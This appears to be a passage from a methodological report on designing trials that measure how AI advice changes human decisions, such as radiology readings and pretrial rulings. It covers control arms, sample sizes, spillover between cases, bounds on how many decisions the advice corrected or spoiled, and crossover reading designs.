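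In time-critical care, entering an extra answer could delay treatment. Everett's doctors took 57 seconds longer per case when they answered first, though the difference could be due to chance, and the radiologists took no longer. Small delays may be harmless when reading routine scans but not when treating a suspected stroke. If an alarm warns of sepsis before a nurse has considered it, there is also no earlier moment to ask for the nurse's answer, and asking whether the patient has sepsis would itself be a warning.

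In some courts, recording a preliminary ruling would be improper. If a judge wrote "detain", saw a low risk score and then released the defendant, the record could cast doubt on the final ruling. The score may also be in the case file from the start. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), earlier studies of how risk scores affect judges used observational data or hypothetical cases in surveys. Researchers can ask for a first answer in hypothetical cases, but judges deciding real cases consider other things besides risk. In the Pennsylvania data behind the rearrest experiment, courts imprisoned 68% of drug offenders charged with felonies and 21% of those charged with misdemeanours, although the two groups were rearrested at almost the same rate.

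### When to use the two-stage design

The two-stage design is the better choice if people will answer first in practice. For example, a hospital may plan to show radiologists the software's result only after they have entered their own reading. A two-stage study then matches the workflow, and any extra thought or stubbornness that comes from answering first is part of the effect to measure.

If people will see the advice at once, a first answer is still worth collecting when the researcher needs to know which decisions switched and can check that asking did not change the results. The researcher can check this by randomly assigning some people to see the advice at once and comparing their final decisions with those of people who answered first, separately for right and wrong advice. The comparison has to use the same kind of answer as the main study, since the rearrest experiment found no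 difference in yes-or-no predictions but a clear one in risk estimates. Even if the groups' averages match closely, different decisions may have switched in each group.

This check takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference like the one in the X-ray study, each group would need over 2,000 decisions with wrong advice, even if the decisions were independent. If the AI is right 80% of the time, that means more than 10,000 decisions per group in total. A smaller study could detect a gap as large as the one in the meal experiment.

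If the researcher can't run this check and people will normally see the advice right away, an unaided control group is the safer way to estimate the overall effect of the advice.

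## Comparing people who see the advice with people who do not

Researchers can withhold the AI's advice for a randomly chosen group of people or cases, called an unaided control arm. People in the other arm can see the advice from the start, without giving a first answer. Comparing the two arms shows how much the advice changed accuracy on average, but not which decisions it changed.

### Running the comparison

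The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the AI on every case in both arms and store its answers. In the control arm nobody sees them, an arrangement that Wang and Baiocchi call silent deployment.
2. Decide at random who sees the advice, or on which cases.
3. Establish the right answer to every case in the same way in both arms.
4. Split the cases in each arm by whether the AI was right, and compare accuracy between the arms separately for its right and its wrong answers.

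It is safe to split the cases by whether the AI was right, because showing the advice can't change that. Randomization therefore keeps the groups comparable among the AI's errors as well as overall. Splitting by something people did after seeing the advice, such as agreeing with it, would compare different kinds of cases.

A hospital that switches the software off for the control arm can still compare overall accuracy. But it can't identify the control cases on which the AI would have been wrong unless it later reruns the same version of the software on those cases. This is harder with chatbots, because their answers depend on what the user types, and people in the control arm type nothing.

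Suppose that people in a trial see the advice for a thousand decisions and do not see it for another thousand similar decisions, with the same accuracies as in the running example.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the advice | 75% | 70% |
| Accuracy with the advice | 85% | 55% |
| Change | +10 points | −15 points |
| Decisions the advice could correct or spoil | 25% | 70% |
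| Ratio estimate | 10 ÷ 25 = 40% | 15 ÷ 70 = 21% |
| True correction or induced-error rate | 45% | 25% |

The overall gain of 5 points doesn't show the loss on cases where the AI was wrong. The 10-point gain also understates how often the advice corrects mistakes, because three-quarters of people were already right and had nothing to correct. Dividing each change by the share of decisions that could change in that direction gives the ratio estimates, 40% for the gain and 21% for the loss.

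Both ratios are too low because they use net changes in accuracy. The 10 right answers that people abandoned offset part of the 90 corrections, and the 5 rescued answers offset part of the 35 induced errors. Each ratio would equal the true rate if advice never pushed anyone away from the answer it recommends. Otherwise, it is a lower limit.

Economists who study persuasion use the same ratio. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) divides the effect of a message by the share of people who would not have given the desired response without it, to exclude "preaching to the converted". It also describes a backward version, which divides the effect by the share who gave the response after exposure, to estimate what share of those responses the message caused. In the advised arm of the example, 90 decisions match wrong advice. The backward estimate is that the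 advice caused 30 of them, or 33%, while the true share is 39%.

### Choosing what to randomize

Researchers can randomize people, so that each clinician always or never sees the advice. They can randomize cases, so that the same clinician sees it for some patients and not for others. Or they can randomize combinations of person and case, which requires several people to judge each case. Of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 189 randomized people and 52 randomized individual decisions. Another 11 randomized groups of people, and 21 did not randomize and only compared answers before and after the advice.

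Randomizing people makes the estimate less precise because clinicians differ in skill. If the group that sees the advice has stronger clinicians by chance, the advice will look better than it is, and having each clinician read more scans won't fix that. Randomizing cases largely removes this problem, since every clinician reads some scans with the advice and some without it. Hard cases may still be split unevenly, but this matters less as the number of cases grows.

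Researchers can balance both readers' skill and cases' difficulty by varying who sees the advice on each case and which cases each reader sees with advice. If 20 radiologists read the same 100 images, for example, each radiologist can see the advice on 50 images, and each image can be shown with advice to 10 radiologists. The readings with and without advice then come from the same radiologists and cover the same images. This design rarely works in a clinic, where one clinician usually decides each case.

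The comparison works only if the control arm stays unaided. A doctor without access may ask a colleague who has it, or consult a public chatbot. If a fifth of control decisions involve the advice anyway, and it has its usual effect there, the measured changes in the example shrink from +10 and −15 points to +8 and −12. Randomizing whole wards or hospitals makes this less likely but leaves far fewer units to compare. Wang and Baiocchi note that if the advice sends more patients to intensive care, it may also take beds from patients in the control arm.

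People may also avoid the control condition. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked 57 software developers to list tasks in advance, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. It reported selection effects severe enough that it began changing the design. In a study like this, a developer who doesn't want to do a task without AI can leave it off the list, so the results describe only the tasks that remain.

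### How many decisions a trial needs

For a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

decisions, where p₀ is accuracy without the advice and p₁ is accuracy with it. For the AI's errors in the example, p₀ is 0.70 and p₁ is 0.55, so n is 7.85 × 0.4575 ÷ 0.0225, or about 160. The AI errs on one case in five, so collecting 160 errors takes 800 decisions per arm. Where the AI is right, n is about 247, but right answers are so common that 310 decisions per arm are enough.

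The trial must therefore be large enough to include enough of the AI's errors, even though the advice has a larger effect in those cases. A more accurate AI requires a larger trial. If the AI is wrong on 5% of cases, getting the same 160 errors takes 3,200 decisions per arm. In a laboratory, researchers can avoid this by choosing cases that the AI gets wrong, but participants who repeatedly see wrong advice may learn to distrust it.

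Measuring an effect precisely also takes more data than detecting it. With 160 AI errors per arm, the 95% confidence interval around the 21% ratio runs from about 7% to 34%. Narrowing it to 5 points on either side would take about 1,200 errors per arm, or 5,900 decisions.

These numbers hold only if decisions are independent. If researchers randomize people, they have to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of relevant decisions per person and r measures how alike one person's decisions are. Suppose each clinician reads 50 cases, the AI is wrong on 10 of them, and r is 0.05. The multiplier is 1.45, so each arm needs 232 AI errors, or 24 clinicians. Randomizing cases would take about 32 clinicians in total instead of 48.

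Asking each clinician to read more cases reduces the number of clinicians needed, but only to a limit. At 500 cases each, the trial would still need 10 clinicians per arm and would use 5,000 decisions per arm instead of 1,200.

Among the trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review that randomized people, the median trial had about 100 people making 25 decisions each. With the error rate and r assumed above, a trial that size could detect the 15-point loss. It would probably miss a loss half as large, because detecting that takes about 620 independent decisions with wrong advice per arm.

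### Inferring acceptance case by case

When many people in both arms judge the same case, researchers can calculate the ratio for each case and then average the ratios. Berger and colleagues did this in *Beyond AI advice* to estimate how often people adopt the AI's answer when it conflicts with their own. The paper compares ordinary AI advice with a scheme in which a person and an AI answer independently and a second person settles any disagreement. Its 10 datasets cover 41,809 choices by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases, but only some include each person's unaided answer.

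| Task | Choices | Where the unaided answers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of beer reviews | 4,650 | A separate group |
| Sentiment of book reviews | 4,550 | A separate group |
| Genuine or deceptive hotel reviews | 1,600 | A separate group |
| True or false news headlines | 9,640 | A separate group |
| Skin cancer, first dataset | 1,508 | The same people, in an earlier phase |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 5,040 | The same people, at least two weeks earlier |
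| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 5,544 | The same people, at least two weeks earlier |
| Skin cancer, second dataset | 480 | The same people, just before the advice |
| Deepfake videos | 3,044 | The same people, just before the advice |
| Rearrest | 5,753 | The same people, just before the advice |

For the four tasks with a separate control group, the researchers estimated acceptance from the difference between that group and the advised group. If a share c of the control group and a share t of the advised group give the AI's answer to a case, the acceptance rate for that case is (t − c) ÷ (1 − c). The researchers set the rate to zero if everyone in the control group gave the AI's answer, or if the advised group gave it less often than the control group. They then averaged the rates over cases, separately for right and wrong advice.

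Pooling all 10 datasets, Berger and colleagues found that when people disagreed with the advice, they adopted it 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. In this report's terms, the correction rate was about 34% and the induced-error rate about 20%. But 49% of the choices come from tasks where the researchers inferred switches, and the rest come from people whose earlier and later answers the researchers could compare directly.

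Setting negative rates to zero makes inferred acceptance too high. Suppose the advice has no effect, and five people in each arm judge the same two cases. On the first case, two people in the control arm and three in the advised arm happen to agree with the AI, so the rate is (0.6 − 0.4) ÷ 0.6, or 33%. On the second case the numbers are reversed, so the rate is (0.4 − 0.6) ÷ 0.4, or −50%, which is set to zero. The average is 17%, although people in each arm agreed with the AI in five of their ten judgments.

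The bias remains in the average over many cases. If everyone has an even chance of agreeing with the AI whether or not they see its advice, and five people judge each case in each arm, the procedure gives an average acceptance rate of 19%, even though the advice has no effect. The hotel-review dataset is close to these conditions, with five control answers per review and unaided accuracy of 51%. The bias should be much smaller for the beer and book reviews, which each had about 90 control answers.

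The other rule pushes the estimate down. Suppose the AI is right on ten cases, and everyone in the control arm already gets five of them right. On each of the other five, half the control arm is wrong, and the advice corrects 40% of those errors. The rule averages five rates of 40% with five zeros, which gives 20%, half the true rate. The first five cases should be excluded because they had no errors to correct.

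A better calculation divides the sum of the changes over all cases by the sum of the opportunities. That gives 0% in the example where the advice did nothing and 40% in the example where it corrected two errors in five. It also counts each opportunity equally, whereas averaging case by case gives a review that misled one person in 90 as much weight as a review that misled 45.

The way advice was classified as wrong is also questionable. In the headlines task, ChatGPT was unsure about 65% of the true headlines, and the researchers followed the original study in counting "unsure" as a wrong answer. Someone who kept believing a true headline was then counted as rejecting wrong advice, even though the chatbot had recommended nothing. Berger and colleagues report that people tended to stick to their own answers in all 10 datasets, so the finding that people resist advice doesn't depend on the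 inferred switches. However, the exact values of 34% and 80% are much less certain.

### When advice on one case affects the next

Randomizing cases assumes that showing the advice on one case doesn't alter decisions on others. This is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption, and it is doubtful when one judge sees a risk score in half of the files. The judge may never get used to the score and largely ignore it, or may learn which factors affect it and use that knowledge in the files without a score.

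Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model the first possibility. Their judge has a default decision for each case and always makes it when there is no score. When a score recommends something else, the judge follows it with a probability that they call responsiveness. This probability depends on earlier cases in one of three ways:

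- Exposure: it rises with the share of earlier cases in which the judge saw a score.
- Limited capacity: it falls with the share in which the judge saw a high-risk score, because the judge can't act on all of them.
- Low trust: it falls with the share in which the judge saw a score that turned out to be wrong.

In the simplest exposure model, a judge's responsiveness is b + as, where s is the share of the judge's earlier cases that had a score. Let ρ be the difference between the detention rate under the scores' recommendations and the judge's default rate. Showing scores in half of each judge's cases gives a measured effect of ρ(b + a/2). Showing them in all of one judge's cases and in none of another's gives ρ(b + a), a difference of aρ/2.

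Suppose b is 0.2, a is 0.4, and the scores recommend detaining 25 percentage points more defendants than judges would by default. Randomizing cases gives an effect of 10 points, and randomizing judges gives 15. A county that plans to show the score in every file needs the 15-point figure. Randomizing cases understates the effect of full use in this example, but overstates it when capacity is limited or trust is low.

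Wang and Baiocchi derive similar errors for accuracy. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a long trial shows its advice on a random half of cases. If people who always have the advice are 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it than first-time users, the trial understates the accuracy gain from showing the advice on every case by 6 points. If experience instead makes them 20 points more likely to agree with right advice and 20 points less likely to agree with wrong advice, the trial understates the gain by 10 points.

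Neither calculation covers a judge who learns from the scores and then decides differently even when no score is shown. Raji and Liu mention this possibility but leave it out of their model. In the running example, suppose clinicians start making some of the AI's mistakes themselves, so that their accuracy without advice on the cases it gets wrong drops from 70% to 64%. If their accuracy with advice stays at 55%, a trial that randomizes cases would show a loss of 9 points instead of 15, because the AI also lowered accuracy in the control arm.

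Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that a recommendation may also stand out more when it appears on only some cases than it would in routine use. That would exaggerate its effect, so researchers can't assume that randomizing cases gives a cautious estimate.

### Evidence from one judge

The best-known data on this question come from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where one judge decided 1,891 cases on 274 dates and saw a pretrial risk score only in even-numbered cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* tests whether showing the score in earlier cases affected later decisions and finds no evidence that it did (p = 0.71). The records don't give the order of cases within a day, so the test can only use the order of the dates.

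Raji and Liu argue that such a test can't detect the spillover in their model. The test compares the real sequence with random reshuffles, but in every reshuffle the judge sees a score in about half of the cases. If seeing scores that often had led the judge to follow them only half-heartedly throughout, the real sequence would look like the reshuffled ones. Their objection is a good reason not to treat the result as proof that spillover was absent, but it isn't evidence that spillover occurred.

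Raji and Liu also compared days. On days when the judge saw scores in a larger share of cases, the judge agreed with the recommendation more often in cases with a score (correlation 0.26) and less often in cases without one (−0.18). This fits the exposure model, but the correlations are weak, and the researchers call the evidence far from conclusive.

To see how much the design could matter, they divided the real cases among imaginary judges who behaved as the model predicts. In one version, two judges each received half of the cases that came with scores. In another, one judge received all of those cases and the other received none. Changing the allocation altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of 10 for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The estimated effects on whether decisions were correct changed far less.

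The simulation can't show that real judges respond this way, because the researchers built that response into the simulated judges. They also treated the real judge's decision as the default even when the judge had seen the score. Liu and colleagues describe the score's overall effect on decisions in the trial as negligible, so an effect 10 times as large could still be modest.

### Designs that prevent or measure spillover

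The simplest way to keep earlier advice from affecting unaided decisions is to randomize people, so that each person either always or never gets the advice. The advised group then also shows what happens when people get the advice for every decision. This was impossible in the Dane County trial, which had only one judge. If colleagues influence one another, researchers have to randomize whole teams or sites.

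A two-level design also measures the spillover. Researchers randomly assign people to see the advice on, say, none, half or all of their cases, and then randomly choose which cases come with advice for the middle group. Comparing this group's unadvised decisions with those of people who never see the advice shows whether advice on one case changes decisions on others. Comparing its advised decisions with those of people who always see the advice shows whether seeing it more often changes how people respond to it. Both comparisons should separate cases where the AI is right from cases where it is wrong, since spillover could improve decisions in one set and worsen them in the other.

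Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design, which also tracks changes over time. Some people always have the advice, some never have it, some gain it partway through, and the rest lose it partway through. The timing of the switch varies from person to person. Comparing these groups in any period after the first gives the global, immediate, habituation and skilling effects defined earlier. With five periods, the design needs at least 10 people, one for each schedule of access to the advice, and many more for useful precision.

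The extra schedules leave fewer people for estimating the effect of full use, and differences in skill between people add noise. Wang and Baiocchi simulated growing automation bias, in which people agree with the AI more as they use it. The stepped design had a smaller total error than randomizing cases once a trial had about 175 decision-makers if full exposure raised agreement by 20 points, or about 3,700 if it raised agreement by only 5 points. In a small trial where researchers expect little spillover, randomizing cases may therefore come closer to the true effect of full use, even though its estimate is biased.

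## Bounding how many decisions the advice corrected and spoiled

A trial with an unaided control arm shows only the net change in accuracy. In the running example, right advice raises the number of right decisions from 600 to 680 out of 800. The advice may have corrected 80 errors and changed nothing else, or it may have corrected 200 errors and led people to abandon 120 right answers. The trial's results can't distinguish these possibilities, but the two accuracies limit how many decisions of each response type there can be. Calculating these limits requires knowing the right answer to every case.

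### Limits from the two accuracies

In the 800 cases where the AI is right, corrected errors outnumber abandoned right answers by 80, so the advice corrected at least 80 errors. It can't have corrected more than 200, because people would have made only 200 errors without it.

On the 200 cases where the AI was wrong, people with the advice were right 30 fewer times than people without it, so the advice must have induced at least 30 errors. It can't have induced more than 90, because people with the advice made 90 errors on these cases.

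| Unaided, then assisted | AI right: possible | AI right: true | AI wrong: possible | AI wrong: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 480 to 600 | 590 | 50 to 110 | 105 |
| Wrong, right | 80 to 200 | 90 | 0 to 60 | 5 |
| Right, wrong | 0 to 120 | 10 | 30 to 90 | 35 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 to 120 | 110 | 0 to 60 | 55 |

Knowing one of the four true numbers for the AI's right answers would let us calculate the other three. If right advice corrected 90 errors, for example, it must also have turned 10 right answers into wrong ones. The same holds for the AI's wrong answers.

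In general, let p₀ be accuracy without the advice and p₁ accuracy with it, for whichever set of cases is under study:

- The share of decisions that went from wrong to right lies between max(0, p₁ − p₀) and min(1 − p₀, p₁).
- The share that went from right to wrong lies between max(0, p₀ − p₁) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

Statisticians call these limits Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. For cases where the AI is right, dividing the share of corrected decisions by 1 − p₀ gives a correction rate of 40% to 100%. For cases where the AI is wrong, dividing the share of spoiled decisions by p₀ gives an induced-error rate of 21% to 64%.

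These ranges are too wide to show whether people can tell good advice from bad. When the advice conflicts with their own answer, people might follow it 100% of the time if it is right and 21% if it is wrong, or 40% if it is right and 64% if it is wrong.

A larger trial with the same accuracies wouldn't narrow the ranges, because every value in each range fits the data exactly. In a small trial, sampling error widens them. With 160 AI errors in each arm, the range for the induced-error rate becomes about 7% to 78%.

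The upper limit on the correction rate is often uninformative. It is 100% whenever people given correct advice answer correctly at least as often as they would answer incorrectly without it, as in most tasks. The range is narrow only when people given correct advice make few errors, because few right answers can then have turned wrong.

### Narrowing the range with groups of cases

Researchers can often narrow the range by calculating limits for separate groups of cases and adding those limits together. Suppose 100 of the 200 scans the AI gets wrong are clear and 100 are blurred. On the clear scans, the AI's mistakes are so obvious that they sometimes prompt a useful second look.

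| AI wrong | Right unaided | Right assisted | Possible induced errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scans (100) | 90 | 95 | 0 to 5 |
| Blurred scans (100) | 50 | 15 | 35 to 50 |
| Sum of the two groups | 140 | 110 | 35 to 55 |
| Without grouping | 140 | 110 | 30 to 90 |

Separating clear scans from blurred ones narrows the range for the induced-error rate to between 25% and 39%. The lower limit rises because the gain on clear scans no longer offsets part of the loss on blurred ones. The upper limit falls because the advice could have spoiled at most five decisions on clear scans, where people with the advice made only five errors, and at most 50 on blurred scans, where unaided people gave only 50 right answers. The decisions must be grouped by something the advice can't change, such as image quality or a clinician's years of experience.

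*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) develops this method for any change that could leave some people worse off. The quantity of interest is the fraction negatively affected, the share of people who would have a good outcome without the change and a bad one with it.

Kallus applied the method to an experiment in France that gave unemployed people standard benefits, public counselling or private counselling. Switching from private to public counselling would slightly raise the average chance of finding work within six months. Without information about the job seekers, the data were consistent with the switch harming nobody. When Kallus took their characteristics into account, the lower limit on the share of people harmed rose above zero, which means the switch would leave some people without work who would otherwise have found it. The range remained wide because the characteristics didn't predict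 employment well. The method can't identify which individuals the switch would harm.

When many people in both arms judge the same cases, each case can form its own group. But with few people per case, the resulting range is too narrow. Suppose the advice has no effect, five people in each arm judge every case, and each has an even chance of being right. The correct range for the share of decisions that the advice spoiled is 0% to 50%. By chance, the advised arm will do worse on some cases, and counting those apparent losses produces an average range of about 12% to 38%, which would lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the advice did harm.

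Kallus reduces this problem by using one part of the data to predict which groups lose from a change and another part to measure their loss. Poor predictions make the range wider than necessary, but it will still be valid in a large randomized trial.

### Assuming that advice never pushes people away

If we assume that advice never pushes anyone away from the answer it recommends (a monotonic response), each range shrinks to a single value. Right advice then can't spoil a right answer and wrong advice can't correct a wrong one, so the net changes of 80 and 30 are the numbers of corrected and induced errors. Both rates are at the lower ends of their ranges, 40% and 21%, which are the ratio estimates calculated earlier.

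Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, use the same assumption to justify the economists' ratio for persuasive messages. They say it measures the persuasion rate, which is the share of people who take an action after seeing a message, among those who would not have taken it otherwise. If the action is giving the AI's answer, the correction rate is the persuasion rate of right advice, and the induced-error rate is that of wrong advice. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) extends the result to people near a cutoff, which could suit software that flags cases above a set score.

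Jun and Lee also deal with people who could see a message but don't. Suppose clinicians with access to correct advice open it on only 80% of cases. They are right on 85% of all cases, compared with 75% in the control arm, and a third of their remaining errors are on cases where they left the advice unopened. Opening it might have corrected all or none of those errors, so the correction rate if clinicians always opened the advice would be between 40% and 60%. If the hospital knows how often clinicians open the advice but not on which cases, the upper limit rises to 100%.

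An older formula, which researchers used to measure the influence of Fox News on voters, gives a single estimate. It divides the effect by the difference in exposure and by the share of people left to persuade. Jun and Lee point out that the result can exceed 100%. Suppose unaided clinicians are wrong on 25% of cases, and all the errors come from the half who would open the advice. If the advice corrects 60% of those errors, accuracy rises by 15 points, and the formula gives 15% ÷ (50% × 25%), or 120%.

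Assuming a monotonic response can be useful even when it doesn't narrow the effect to a single value. *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025) combines this assumption with another to study television debates. The lower limits on the debates' effect are always zero and the upper limits are small, which suggests that the debates had little influence overall.

### When people move away from the advice

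McLaughlin and Spiess argue that people have little reason to defy a sensible recommendation, because a manager can follow it if it seems right and ignore it if it seems wrong. Defiance would make sense if the system recommended bad applicants, or if managers had incentives to work against it. This is an argument about what a reasonable person would do, and their experiment didn't measure how often people defied the advice.

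An expert can have good reasons to reject AI advice that she would have agreed with on her own. A radiologist may know that the software often mistakes old scars for tumours. Without the software, she might call a doubtful shadow a tumour, but when the software flags it, she may decide it is one of those scars. Other people may reject the advice because they distrust AI in general or want to show their independence.

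In the knee MRI study described earlier, about half of the changed diagnoses moved away from the advice. Comparing agreement before and after the advice, and assuming a monotonic response (that advice never moves a diagnosis away from it), would suggest that the AI moved almost nobody toward its advice.

Some of those changes may have had nothing to do with the advice, since people don't always give the same answer twice. This inconsistency also complicates the assumption, which requires that a clinician who misses a fracture through inattention would have had the same lapse without the advice. Otherwise, random lapses would make some people appear to move away from advice that had no effect on them.

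A trial contradicts the assumption if right advice lowers accuracy or wrong advice raises it, either overall or in a group that researchers defined in advance. For the clear scans above, for example, wrong advice raised the number of right decisions from 90 to 95. With many small groups, a few such reversals will occur by chance, so the test has to allow for the number of comparisons. Finding no reversal doesn't prove the assumption, because movements towards and away from the advice can cancel out within every group.

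Two-stage studies can show individual people moving away from the advice. To distinguish this from ordinary inconsistency, researchers need another group that answers twice without seeing any advice.

If people seem to move away from the advice only rarely, researchers can calculate how much this would matter. In the running example, if right advice made people abandon 2% of their 600 right answers, it must have corrected 92 errors to produce a net gain of 80. The correction rate would then be 46% instead of 40%. Each additional 1% of right answers abandoned would raise that rate by 3 percentage points. Where the AI is wrong, if its advice led people to correct 10% of their 60 unaided errors, the induced-error rate would rise from 21% to 26%. These figures are more useful than the full range if another study has measured how often people move away from similar advice.

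McLaughlin and Spiess use worst-case reasoning to decide which recommendations to give when they have records only of unaided decisions. They assume a monotonic response and a minimum ratio between how often people comply when they would otherwise be wrong and how often they comply when they would otherwise be right. In the running example, the true ratio is 45% to 25%, or 1.8. With a minimum near zero, their method's only recommendation in the hiring experiment was to hire a personality type whose applicants were all good. With higher minimums it made more recommendations, including those that led to the best decisions in the experiment. But they couldn't tell from the unaided decisions alone which minimum was correct.

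### Bounds for a model that no trial has tested

Developers often update software faster than researchers can run trials. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, use data from an earlier trial to limit the average outcome that a new model would produce. They run the new model on the cases in the trial and compare its predictions with the right answers and with the predictions people actually saw. Their method needs a known minimum and maximum for the outcome, and makes three further assumptions about how predictions affect it:

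- Counterfactual correctness: on any case, a correct prediction leads to an outcome at least as good as an incorrect one would.
- Performance monotonicity: people put more trust in a model with a better record on that kind of case. The same prediction from a better model therefore leads to an equal or better outcome if it is right, and an equal or worse one if it is wrong.
- Neutral prediction: when a model gives a neutral output, such as raising no alert, people act as they would without the model. This assumption is optional, but it can narrow the range.

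In the running example, suppose an updated AI is still right on the 800 cases and also gets 100 of the other 200 right. It has a better record than the old version on every kind of case, and people are equally accurate on the 100 cases it now gets right and the 100 it still gets wrong. The outcome is whether the final decision is right.

| Cases | Right with the old version | Lowest with the new version | Highest with the new version |
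|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions right (800) | 680 | 680 | 800 |
| Only the new version right (100) | 55 | 70 | 100 |
| Both versions wrong (100) | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| All (1,000) | 790 | 750 | 955 |

In the first row, people trust the new version at least as much as the old one, so they do at least as well. In the second, people given correct advice must do at least as well as they would unaided, and unaided they would get 70 of these cases right. In the third, greater trust could lead people to follow all of the new version's errors.

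People's accuracy with the new version is therefore between 75.0% and 95.5%. That is better than the 74% they achieve unaided, but it may be worse than the 79% they achieve with the old version, even though the new version's advice is more accurate. If people trusted the two versions equally, the range would be 80.5% to 83.5%. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how much an improved record would change people's trust.

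Trial data can refute each assumption. To test counterfactual correctness, researchers take the cases where two models disagreed and one was right. If average outcomes were better with the wrong model, the assumption is false. To test performance monotonicity, they take the cases where two models with different records made the same prediction. If the prediction was correct, outcomes shouldn't be worse with the model that had the better record, and if it was incorrect, they shouldn't be better. The neutral-prediction assumption is false if outcomes differ between two models on cases where both gave the neutral output.

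These tests compare averages, so they can miss harm to individuals. Zhang and colleagues also note that an assumption may hold for every tested model and fail for the next one. If doctors act against the predictions, counterfactual correctness may fail, and the same behaviour undermines a monotonic response.

The researchers tried the method on simulated bail decisions and court appearances, using the characteristics and risk scores of defendants in the Dane County trial. The outcome was a score from 0 to 1, higher if the defendant appeared in court and slightly lower if the judge required bail. The right answer was whether the defendant would miss court if released without bail.

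In the first two simulations, an earlier trial had compared no alerts with alerts for risk scores above 3. The other simulations had only data from before any alerts. The last column shows the width of the range from an earlier method by Chen and Oberst, which doesn't use whether individual predictions were correct.

| New model | Earlier data | Range | True value | Width | Width with earlier method |
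|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts for scores above 1 | Trial | 0.430 to 0.761 | 0.726 | 0.331 | 0.704 |
| Alerts from a different risk score | Trial | 0.616 to 0.737 | 0.728 | 0.121 | 0.362 |
| Alerts for scores above 3 | No alerts | 0.624 to 0.764 | 0.696 | 0.140 | 0.281 |
| Alerts for scores above 1 | No alerts | 0.349 to 0.803 | 0.695 | 0.454 | 0.802 |
| Alerts for scores above 3, some right answers missing | No alerts | 0.586 to 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.204 | 0.281 |

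Every range contained the true value and was narrower than the one from the earlier method. The range also contained the true value in all 100 repetitions of the first simulation. The ranges were wider for models that raised more alerts, because the data then included fewer comparable decisions. Alerting for scores above 1 flagged 80% of defendants, compared with 28% for scores above 3.

Even the narrower ranges may not help a court choose between models. In the third and fourth simulations, the two alert thresholds produced almost identical outcomes (0.696 and 0.695), but their ranges were 0.140 and 0.454 wide. Seeing an alert always made the simulated judges more likely to require bail, so the results don't show how the method would perform with judges who sometimes react against the advice.

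## Having the same person decide with and without the advice

The ranges from a trial with separate arms are wide because nobody in it decides the same case with and without the advice. In a crossover design, each person decides under both conditions. Unlike the two-stage design, it doesn't ask for an answer just before showing the advice, so people can use the advice as they would in ordinary work.

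### Different cases or the same cases

In one kind of crossover, as in a trial that randomizes cases, each person decides some cases with the advice and other, similar cases without it. If a radiologist is right on 79% of cases with the advice and 74% without it, the advice raised her accuracy by about 5 points. This is only her average net change, and the estimate is imprecise. With 100 cases in each condition, the 95% confidence interval extends about 12 points either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to 5 points either side would take about 550 cases per condition.

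In the other kind, each person decides the same cases twice, in separate sessions, so differences in difficulty between two sets of cases no longer matter. If the radiologist reads the same 100 cases in both sessions and her answers differ on a fifth of them, the interval shrinks to about 9 points either side. Researchers can also compare the two answers to each case and count the errors that the advice appears to have corrected or caused.

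### Setting up the sessions

Radiology has settled conventions for such studies. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) is the US Food and Drug Administration's non-binding guidance for makers of software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images. It recommends having several clinicians read a set of cases with and without the software. If every clinician reads every case, the study is "fully crossed", which gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases.

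For software that clinicians consult only after their own reading, the guidance suggests a two-stage design. For software that is visible from the start, it describes a crossover:

1. Randomly divide the cases into groups A and B.
2. In the first session, have clinicians read group A without the software and group B with it.
3. Wait at least four weeks.
4. In the second session, have them read group A with the software and group B without it.

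Swapping the groups is called counterbalancing. Suppose practice makes everyone 4 points more accurate in the second session. If all the unaided readings came first, a true gain of 5 points would look like 9. With counterbalancing, practice raises both averages by 2 points and the difference stays at 5.

But counterbalancing doesn't correct the counts of individual switches. Suppose that in 40 of 1,000 cases, practice turns a wrong first answer into a right second one. In the half of the cases that people first read unaided, 20 of these improvements look like errors that the advice corrected. In the half that they first read with the advice, the other 20 look like errors that the advice caused, because people were wrong with it and later right without it.

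Many studies don't counterbalance the order of the two conditions. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) reviewed 110 experiments from two radiology journals and found 68 in which memory of a first reading could affect a second. Only 22 of these counterbalanced the order, while 15 showed at least one condition in the same position to everyone and 12 didn't report the order. In *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography*, for example, four radiologists read every mammogram unaided and then with AI six weeks later, so any improvement from practice would count as an effect of the AI.

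Researchers also have to choose between more cases and more readers per case. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, 16 radiologists split 480 prostate scans, 30 each. This took 960 readings, but would have taken 15,360 if every radiologist had read every scan. However, researchers can't learn much about any one radiologist from 30 scans.

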